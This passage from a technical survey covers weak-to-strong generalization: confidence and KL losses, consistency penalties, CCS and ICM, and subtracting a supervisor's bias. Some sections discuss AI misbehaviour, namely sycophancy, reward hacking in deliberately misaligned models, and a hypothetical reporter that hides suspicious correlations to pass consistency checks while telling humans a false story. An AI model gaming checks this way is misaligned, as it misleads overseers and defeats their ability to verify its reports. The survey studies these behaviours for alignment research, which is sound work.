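Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half the examples fall above it, because their tasks had about equal numbers of yes and no answers. Without this rule, a student could satisfy the second term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. The rule made little difference in most runs but helped significantly in a few. It requires the developer to know or estimate the proportion of each answer, and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

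The weight α starts at zero, rises steadily over the first fifth of training, and then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The warm-up matters because a high α can lock a student into its answers. Once α reaches 0.5, no label can by itself move the student across a threshold of 0.5. For example, if α is 0.5 and the supervisor assigns the true answer a probability of 0.3, the target is 0.65 for a student above the threshold and 0.15 for a student below it, so each stays on its own side.

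In this example, the label can change the student's answer only while α is below 0.29, which covers roughly the first tenth of training. After that, the answer can change only through what the student learns from other questions or through a shift in the threshold. The anchor therefore mixes the pretrained belief with whatever the student learned from the labels early on.

### What the confidence loss achieved

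On the 22 language tasks, the loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. On many tasks the student recovered almost the whole gap. It also copied far fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the best cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's labels, although it had trained only on those labels.

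The loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when student and supervisor were close in size. A small gap leaves the student with fewer correct beliefs to preserve. In EleutherAI's retest with open models, a version of this loss was the only modification that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

The gain nearly disappeared when every prompt included the supervisor's answer, which made imitation easy. The confidence loss reached an average PGR of only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, though it still did slightly better than naive fine-tuning. Results varied widely, and several tasks still showed real gains. A plausible explanation is that the student learns to copy the prompt during the warm-up, in its first few hundred examples, so the supervisor's answer becomes its own current belief and the loss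 reinforces it.

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler loss terms that push the student's probability away from 0.5. These helped in early tests with linear probes but generally did worse than the main loss in full fine-tuning. They gave negative results when one answer was much more common than the other.

Another variant sets the target for each answer proportional to the supervisor's probability times the student's. If the supervisor gives the truth 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the products are 0.24 for the truth and 0.14 for the alternative, which normalize to a target of 0.63 for the truth. If the student gives the truth 0.99, the target is 0.98. The target always shifts from the student's belief toward the answer the supervisor favors, but the shift is small when the student is confident. This loss beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence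 loss. Since it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, developers might be able to adapt it to text generation.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence also appears in the term that fits the student to the weak labels. Ordinary cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the "forward" divergence, KL(supervisor‖student). In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues tested the "reverse" divergence, KL(student‖supervisor), instead. They argue that forward KL makes the student cover every answer to which the supervisor assigns some probability, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the answers to which the supervisor assigns high probability.

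Neither divergence contains the pretrained belief, and both are smallest when the student copies the supervisor exactly. They differ in how strongly a label pulls on the student during training. Measured on the student's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the pulls are

- forward: p − q
- reverse: p(1 − p) × (student's log-odds − supervisor's log-odds)

If the supervisor gives the true answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the pull toward the supervisor is 0.50 under forward KL and 0.36 under reverse KL. If the student gives it 0.99, the pull rises to 0.69 under forward KL and falls to 0.05 under reverse KL. In a short training run, reverse KL therefore works as a mild anchor for beliefs that are already strong, whether they are right or wrong.

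Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes to judge which chatbot replies were more harmless or more helpful, using 4,000 weak labels for each task. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data. Reverse cross-entropy, which omits the term for the student's uncertainty, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. The student still fell short of its supervisor in a couple of settings with the reverse losses. Adding the confidence loss gave a modest gain on the harmlessness data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) offers theoretical support, finding that a student can surpass its supervisor more easily when its predictions are more confident.

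Yao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for students that train only their last layer with reverse KL. If some setting of that layer reproduces the truth exactly, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the divergence between student and supervisor. But if the layer can also reproduce the supervisor exactly, the divergence is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. The proof also assumes that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two of them is also available.

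They warn that reverse KL may amplify severe noise. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives mixed evidence on this. The researchers inverted half of the weak labels. On the harmlessness data, reverse KL did worse than cross-entropy in five of six model pairs, in one case scoring 30.2% against 40.4%, both below chance. On the helpfulness data, it did better in five of six. When they inverted 10% to 40% of the labels, another measure, the squared Hellinger distance, was the most robust.

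### Trusting the student only where it knows the answer

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) compared several of these losses on three tasks: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading (CosmosQA). The student was always Qwen-14B. The table gives the PGR, with the paper's own method in the last column.

| Supervisor and task | Naive | Confidence loss | Product target | Reverse KL | Selective |
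|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Reverse KL improved on naive fine-tuning every time, though sometimes only slightly. The confidence loss gave larger gains on SciQ, but on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor it left the student less accurate than the supervisor. This is the opposite of the earlier pattern, in which the loss helped most when the gap was largest. GPT-2 was right on only 65% of BoolQ items, and the naive student barely did better. The student may have had few correct answers by the time the loss began to reinforce them. With the better supervisor, the loss nearly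 doubled the PGR.

The selective method addresses the weakness of a single β by choosing between the student's answer and the weak label for each question. Lang and colleagues train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using other datasets with correct labels. Where that predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, smoothed by averaging in the labels of similar questions. Without the prediction step, the PGR with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor fell from 0.45 to 0.21 on CosmosQA and from 0.41 to 0.31 on BoolQ.

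The predictor transferred reasonably well between tasks, including from science questions to commonsense reading. But training it requires questions with known answers, and it may not detect mistakes on questions that no one can check.

### Improving the beliefs before the labels arrive

A developer can also try to improve the student's starting point before fine-tuning it on weak labels. Burns and colleagues did this in reward modeling by giving the student extra training on chatbot conversations, which helped. They took the idea from earlier work in which a model trained to predict online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment. They hoped that training on chatbot replies would likewise give the student a clearer representation of the replies' quality.

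The student learned to predict the text of every reply, including those that human raters had ranked worst, so the text did not directly reveal which replies people preferred. The extra training also improved the ceiling model, and the gain in PGR was measured against this higher ceiling, so it reflects more than a general improvement in the student. PGR also rose when the supervisors received the same training. To rule out leakage, Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

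### Modeling the supervisor's mistakes

Bayes' rule gives a more principled way to weigh a label against a prior belief. It multiplies the student's prior odds of "yes" against "no" by the probability of the supervisor's label if the answer is "yes", divided by the probability of that label if the answer is "no".

Suppose the question is whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. The student gives "yes" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the supervisor answers "no". If the supervisor is right 70% of the time whether or not there was a swap, the odds fall to about 1.7 to 1, and the student should still favor "yes", at 63%. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the student should lower its probability to 31%. But if the fake is good enough that the supervisor would answer "no" either way, the label carries no information and the student should stay at 80%.

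The right weight therefore depends on the question, and finding it requires a model of when the supervisor makes mistakes. A student that represented the truth separately from the supervisor's mistakes could predict every label, including the wrong ones, without changing its representation of the truth.

Giving each label less weight doesn't have this effect. In the first section's example, halving the weight of every label reduces the imitator's advantage from about 2,200 units of loss to 1,100, but doubling the number of labels restores it. Capping the labels' total influence would do more, because the thousandth example of the same mistake adds almost no evidence about the truth.

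The labels alone don't determine which part of a prediction is truth and which part is the supervisor's mistake. A student that stores the supervisor's opinion as the truth can predict the labels as well as one that models the truth and the mistakes separately. Only the student's prior can favor the correct division, so this approach also depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### When the pretrained belief is wrong

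No anchor can correct a mistake that the supervisor and the pretrained model share. If the supervisor assigns the true answer a probability of 0.3 and the pretrained model assigns it 0.4, every weighted average lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so no β produces the right answer. The anchor may even do harm, because it also weakens the effect of correct labels on related questions, which could have led the student to the right answer.

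Such shared mistakes are probably rarer in the experiments than they would be with human supervisors. The experiments used small models as supervisors, and many of those models' errors came from limited capacity, which the student didn't share. People also wrote the benchmarks' answers and most of the pretraining text, so the pretrained belief and the official answer tend to agree. A human labeler has learned from many of the same sources as the student. If a misconception is common, the labeler may hold it and the pretrained model may repeat it with confidence, in which case a strong anchor would preserve it.

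Chess gives an example of human habits in a pretrained model. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, who didn't always play the best move. Pretraining on these games gave the students a strong starting point, and some that were then trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the pretrained model. An anchor could have prevented that decline, but it would also have favored the moves that good amateurs tend to play.

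The results on language tasks are consistent with this objection but could have other explanations. The confidence loss sometimes failed on benchmarks where larger models did worse even with correct labels, which suggests that the larger models didn't have better beliefs about those tasks. A more direct test would use questions that experts can answer but most people get wrong, with labels from people who hold the popular view. Burns and colleagues suggest using third graders to supervise their strongest models. That would test whether a student imitates human errors, but a large model probably doesn't share most of a child's misconceptions.

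An anchor can also leave out knowledge that the pretrained model never expresses. When asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the model may give the answer a person watching the camera would write, even if the network represents the theft internally. p₀ is then the human simulator's answer, and a KL penalty keeps the student close to it. The confidence loss has a better chance of avoiding this because its anchor changes during training. But it strengthens whichever way of answering the student learns early on, which could be using the internal representation of the diamond or predicting the human observer.

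## Requiring the student's answers to be logically consistent

A consistency penalty compares the student's answers with each other, rather than with the pretrained model's answers as an anchor does. True answers can't contradict one another, but a supervisor who makes mistakes will sometimes give contradictory labels. A student that has to be consistent can't copy those contradictions, and answering truthfully is one way to avoid them.

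The penalty needs no correct labels, so it also works on questions that no one can answer yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses the idea to test predictions. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, we can tell before the election that something is wrong with its forecasts. The paper measures such errors by how much a trader could earn from them. Someone who sold a $1 bet on each party at 60 cents would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

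### The constraints and the loss

The literature uses a handful of constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 |
| Swapped comparison | The probabilities of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" add up to 1 |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C |
| Exclusive answers | Two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct |
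| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer |

Swapped comparisons are especially easy to generate, and AI agents searching for training methods have used them too. All five constraints apply to a single student, unlike agreement between separately trained students.

The developer adds the violations to the usual loss:

L = CE(weak labels, student's answers) + λC

Here C measures how badly the student breaks the constraints, and λ sets the weight on C. If the student assigns probability p to a statement and p′ to its negation, a common choice is C = (p + p′ − 1)².

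### An error the penalty catches and one it misses

Suppose a supervisor compares 100 pairs of chatbot replies and sees each pair in both orders. On 60 pairs it picks the better reply both times. On the other 40 it picks whichever reply comes first. Its labels are 80% accurate, and the errors are systematic.

On each of those 40 pairs, the two labels contradict each other, so exactly one is wrong. An imitator that gives each label 90% probability violates the constraint by 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, for a penalty of 0.64λ. A truth-reporting student that gives the better reply 90% probability in both orders incurs no penalty, but its cross-entropy is about 2.2 higher because of the wrong label. The truth-reporting student therefore has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 3.4.

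But a student that answers 50% in both orders does even better on these pairs. It also incurs no penalty, and its cross-entropy over the two labels is 1.39, compared with 2.41 for the truth-reporting student. This is because the contradiction implies that one label is wrong, but not which one. The penalty does remove the benefit of tracking the order of the replies. The student then has to learn to judge quality from the 60 pairs with consistent labels, and if what it learns generalizes to the other 40, it will lean toward the better reply there too.

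Now suppose the supervisor always prefers the longer reply. Swapping the replies or rewording the question doesn't change which reply is longer, and if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. The imitator therefore incurs no penalty at any λ and keeps its full cross-entropy advantage on every wrong label.

Any supervisor that gives each reply a single score and prefers the higher one passes the swap and transitivity checks, however bad its scores are. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues built their reward models this way, computing each preference from the difference between two scores. Neither check could have detected an error in those weak labels, yet reward modeling was the task where naive students recovered least.

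### Contrast-consistent search

The idea of finding truth through consistency became prominent with contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and uses no labels. It turns each question into a pair of statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's internal activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and likewise for "No", so that the last word alone doesn't separate them. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true. With p₊ for the "Yes" statement and p₋ for the "No" statement, the loss is

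L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is the negation constraint. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, like the undecided student above, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 for both a statement and its negation give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01. Reversing every answer leaves a consistent probe's loss unchanged, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues called whichever group true that gave the better score against the correct answers. They also describe a way to identify the true group in principle without labels, using statements joined by "and". Weak labels could identify it too, if they are right more than half the time.

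Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the model, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that this loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words, a probe can set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

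Their experiments varied which feature of the text was prominent. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the topic those views were about.

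Alice's opinion is a simple example of an answer that imitates the supervisor. It satisfies the negation constraint as well as the truth does, because Alice doesn't think a review is both positive and negative. The consistency term also may not have contributed much to CCS's earlier success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a finding that just taking the direction in which the paired activations vary most, without a consistency term, is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS.

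### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than an absence of contradictions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(label | question, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions.

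The sum measures "mutual predictability". It is high when the labels follow one concept that the model already has. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
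4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it changes U by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat until every example has a label, then fine-tune the model on the result.

Step 4 lets the search escape from a bad start. With the published settings, if a change lowers the score by 5, the search keeps it about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% at step 1,000. The search takes two to four steps per example on average.

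With α at its usual starting value of 50, a contradiction affects the score no more than a change of 0.04 in the total log-probability does. The labels' consistency therefore comes mostly from the repair in step 3, which Wen and colleagues added because maximizing the score alone left many contradictions.

The experiments tested ICM on judging solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), identifying common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless chatbot reply (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The students were Llama 3.1 models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

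| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's labels) |
| Blog authorship | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

On the blog task, consistent labels were often wrong. Five human annotators gave labels that stayed perfectly consistent when the posts were swapped, but were only 60% accurate on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples. A penalty for inconsistency under swapping would not have corrected these errors. ICM reached about 80% accuracy by ignoring the human labels and using a concept the model had learned in pretraining.

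Without the consistency checks, results on TruthfulQA got only moderately worse. On Alpaca, however, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which makes each label very easy to predict from the others. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the logical checks mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

ICM can't find a concept that the model has no reason to apply. In one test, the model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model wasn't told this, and ICM did no better than guessing. A supervisor's labels, even flawed ones, would have carried some information about this preference, but ICM can't use them.

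In a more realistic comparison, Wen and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of replies. Here too, the model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. The human-label model scored 66% on two difficult test sets, where most of the other reward models were near chance. Chat assistants trained against the two reward models performed about equally well overall. The ICM version was better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

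### Where the supervision comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how a method without labels can match one that has them. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under the model, which is the log-probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. Maximizing coherence is the same as choosing the answers with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines description length. The supervision comes from the pretraining data, so the method works when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. They prove a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

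ICM uses a variant of this objective in which every answer depends on all the others, and the difference matters when wrong answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the pretrained model assigns 60% to the true labels for two questions, 30% to both labels being reversed, and 5% to each mixed case. The true labels have twice the joint probability of the reversed ones. ICM instead multiplies the probability of each label given the other, which gives 0.85 for the true labels and 0.73 for the reversed ones. The scores are close because the reversed labels predict each other almost as well as the true ones do, and ICM's score leaves out how unlikely they were to begin with.

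In practice the search was fairly robust to this. When Wen and colleagues started it with entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately. But if a misconception fits the pretrained model's predictions better than the truth does, both objectives will favor the misconception, as an anchor would.

### Stress tests

Most benchmarks in this area make the truth easy to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that make it harder to find. They tested CCS and several other linear probes on Llama 3.1 models, along with "bootstrapped" prompting, which repeatedly relabels examples using the model's own earlier answers. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They also tested "easy-to-hard"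 probes, which are trained on correct labels for simple questions about which number is larger.

**Distracting features.** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another version, one solution had extra exclamation points and question marks, and most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. In a third, one solution used a different tense, and most methods stayed within 2 points.

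The professor's answer is a coherent belief, like Alice's, and it is the distraction most like a human supervisor's opinion. The prompt asked whether political statements from the LIAR dataset were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

**Unbalanced data.** A developer looking for rare failures may have training examples that are almost all safe. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 50% is chance. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, exceeded 75%. It reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

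The last test mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answers. A good method should be confident about the math and undecided about the politics. Some methods judged the math well, but all of them were nearly as confident about the politics.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. The other adds correct labels from easy questions to the CCS loss, or uses them to decide which probes to trust. Both helped on some tests. On LIAR, for example, combinations of one type of probe were the only methods that didn't follow political leaning more than factual accuracy. But neither remedy worked reliably across the tests.

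None of these methods fine-tuned a student on a supervisor's labels, so the tests don't measure how a consistency penalty would perform alongside weak labels, but they do bear on what the penalty could add. Weak labels from a supervisor who trusts the professor would push the student further toward the professor's answer, and the negation constraint would not counteract this.

### Consistency across prompts

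Burns and colleagues combined weak labels with a consistency term in their 2023 experiments. The student rephrased each question, and an added loss penalized it for answering the two versions differently. This did not improve results on the language tasks they tried. One likely reason is that a supervisor's systematic errors often don't depend on how a question is worded. If the supervisor misunderstands a scientific principle, a student that copies the misunderstanding can give the same wrong answer to both versions and avoid the penalty.

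Related work on consistency training targets a more specific fault called sycophancy. Language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The suggestion is like a supervisor's opinion placed in the prompt, which made imitation so easy in the earlier weak-to-strong experiments. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer with the suggestion as it gave without it. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations to match with and without the suggestion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that the two methods reduced sycophancy equally well in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

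However, the model learns to ignore the suggestion rather than judge whether it is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two open models with BCT, ACT and two similar methods. They then added either a right or a wrong suggestion to questions that the models got wrong on their own. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterward, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for right suggestions as for wrong ones. A student trained this way would copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes but would also learn less from its correct answers.

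The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the suggestion's harmful influence.

Consistency training can make a model worse if its own answers are already faulty. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started from models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models that tended to confirm a user's wrong arithmetic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but results varied so much between runs that the direction of the effect is uncertain. In models that exploited flaws in how their work was scored (reward hacking), ACT cut the misbehavior by 55.2 points and BCT cut it by 48.5.

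Their explanation is that reward hacking takes many different forms, which consistency breaks up, while agreeing with the user is a single stable strategy. They found some support for this by comparing the training labels from a small and a large model. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

This is consistent with the results of Irpan and colleagues, who started from a model whose answers were usually sound when the prompt contained no suggestion. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave faulty answers even to those prompts, so training them to match their own answers spread the errors. The same could happen to a student that has already learned a coherent error from weak labels, because adding a consistency penalty then would tend to make the error more uniform.

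### When the imitator is consistent too

For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues consider a stronger version of the penalty, based on patterns across many scenes instead of contradictions within one. If tampering occurs in two almost identical scenes but a person could see it in only one, a reporter that mentions it only in that scene is probably simulating the person.

They also describe a subtler sign. Suppose a harmless-looking action makes it 49% likely that someone tampers with the camera, but people think the chance is 1%. There is also a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief. The diamond then looks safe in about half of these scenes, far more often than people would expect. The human simulator attributes each such scene to one of two causes that a person considers equally unlikely, so it reports tampering in about 25% of all scenes and a safe diamond in another 25%.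 It almost never reports both, although two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of scenes and a safe diamond in 1%, with no such pattern. Penalizing suspicious correlations like this would favor the translator.

Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a reporter that learns to pass the consistency checks. It starts with the story a person would believe, looks for correlations that a person would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to hide them. They suspect that some strategy like this always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, but they think people usually choose between consistent stories in other ways, such as preferring simple explanations that have worked before.

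A very strong penalty could favor the imitator, because a truth-reporting student isn't perfectly consistent in practice. Suppose it gets 5% of statements wrong and, independently, 5% of their negations, so that it contradicts itself on 9.5% of pairs. A student that imitates a person with settled but false beliefs may never contradict itself, so a larger λ increases its advantage. If people design the checks around their own mistaken beliefs about how events are related, true answers will also fail some of them.

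Christiano and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that keeping a false story consistent takes computation. The simulator can treat each scene separately, but a reporter that has to pass checks across scenes must compute its answers for many others, because it can't predict which ones a check will use. Answering honestly might be the way to pass that needs the least computation. A developer could then combine the consistency penalty with a penalty on computation, so that a cheating reporter is penalized for the extra computation it needs.

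This depends on how much computation the cheating takes. To hide the correlations, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to do so would take too much computation. But it might instead use a smaller model of the world that is only slightly better than a person's. If a person's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, a million runs of the intermediate model take about 1/500,000 as much computation as one pass through the predictor. The intermediate model would miss most of what the predictor represents, but it may still catch the largest human errors, which probably cause the most suspicious correlations. Christiano and colleagues consider their counterexample far from conclusive and leave open whether some check would give honesty a large enough advantage.

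The argument about computation also applies only to false stories that are hard to keep consistent. Hiding a theft from every possible cross-check might be hard, but a student that follows the simple rule of preferring the longer reply stays consistent without extra computation.

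## Modelling the supervisor's bias separately and subtracting it

A preference for longer replies passes every consistency check, but a very simple model can predict it. In product-of-experts training, the developer uses this by first training a deliberately limited "bias-only" model to predict the supervisor's labels from shallow cues such as length. The developer then trains the student in combination with that model, so the student only has to account for what the cues don't explain. At test time, the developer uses the student alone.

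### How the subtraction works

Let p(k) be the student's probability for answer k and b(k) the bias-only model's. During training the developer multiplies the two, which is the same as adding their logarithms, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p̂(k) = p(k)b(k) / Σⱼ p(j)b(j)

The loss is the cross-entropy of p̂ against the weak label y. Its gradient with respect to the student's score (logit) for answer k is

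p̂(k) − 1 if k = y, and p̂(k) otherwise.

Ordinary fine-tuning has the same gradient with p in place of p̂. The pull toward the label is therefore 1 − p̂(y) instead of 1 − p(y). For a yes-or-no question it takes these values:

| Bias-only model's probability for the label | Pull if the student gives the label 0.5 | Pull if the student gives the label 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 (same as ordinary training) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
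| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the bias-only model gives the label a probability of 0.9 and the student is undecided, the training signal toward that label falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the example does little to teach the student the cue. Labels that contradict the cue produce a stronger signal than usual, even when the student already agrees with them.

With enough data and capacity, p̂ comes to match the supervisor's own probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, the student's log-odds then equal the supervisor's log-odds minus the bias-only model's. (The product-target loss in the section on anchors also multiplies two probabilities, but it puts the product in the target, so it adds the supervisor's opinion instead of subtracting it.)

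Suppose the longer of two replies is better in half of all pairs. The supervisor picks the longer reply 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. A student that fits these labels perfectly favors the longer reply in every pair, so it is right only half the time.

A bias-only model that uses only length assigns a 77.5% probability that the longer reply is labeled better. If the student can distinguish pairs where the longer reply is better from pairs where it is worse, subtracting the bias model's log-odds leaves the student's probability for the longer reply at 85% in the first case and 30% in the second. The student then favors the better reply in every pair, although only 67.5% of its training labels were correct.

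The method works here because the supervisor sometimes picks the better reply despite its bias toward length. Its labels that favor the shorter reply are right 89% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, so it makes sense to give them more influence on the student. If the supervisor instead picked the longer reply 90% of the time regardless of quality, its labels for the shorter reply would be right only half the time, and subtracting the bias would leave the student at 50% accuracy on everything.

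### Shortcuts in natural language inference

Researchers developed the method in 2019 for a problem in which the labels were correct. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and often produced a contradiction by just adding "not". In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still scored 61.8% on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.2%.

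Another shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. A challenge set called HANS tests for this with pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) use bias-only models with hand-picked cues and test the student on challenge sets and ordinary test data. The reading-comprehension row uses BiDAF, an older network, and the other rows use BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters.

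| Challenge set | Score on it, before → after | Ordinary test data, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HANS (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Reading passages with a misleading sentence added (Clark and colleagues) | 42.5 → 47.2 | 80.6 → 78.6 |
| HANS (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 61.9 → 66.3 | 84.5 → 84.2 |
| SNLI pairs that the hypothesis alone doesn't give away (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 80.5 → 82.2 | 90.5 → 90.1 |
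| Fact-checking with balanced claims (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 56.5 → 66.3 | 86.0 → 86.5 |

The small losses on ordinary data are expected, because the shortcut works there. On HANS, a cruder method called reweighting did slightly better than the product. It gives each example a weight of 1 − b(y), so examples the cue predicts well count for less. But reweighting needs some examples on which the cue clearly fails. When Clark and colleagues added a cue that only ruled out one of the three answers, the bias-only model gave the right answer a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. In that test, reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the product raised it to 77.3%.

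The product also has trouble when the cue's reliability varies. Its justification assumes that, once we know the label, the cue gives no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second marker that showed whether the cue was reliable. When it wasn't, the student learned to cancel out the bias-only model and assigned only 22.5% probability to the answer the cue suggested, whereas an unbiased student would assign 33%. Similarly, if a supervisor favoured long technical answers but not long recipes, the student could learn to prefer short recipes.

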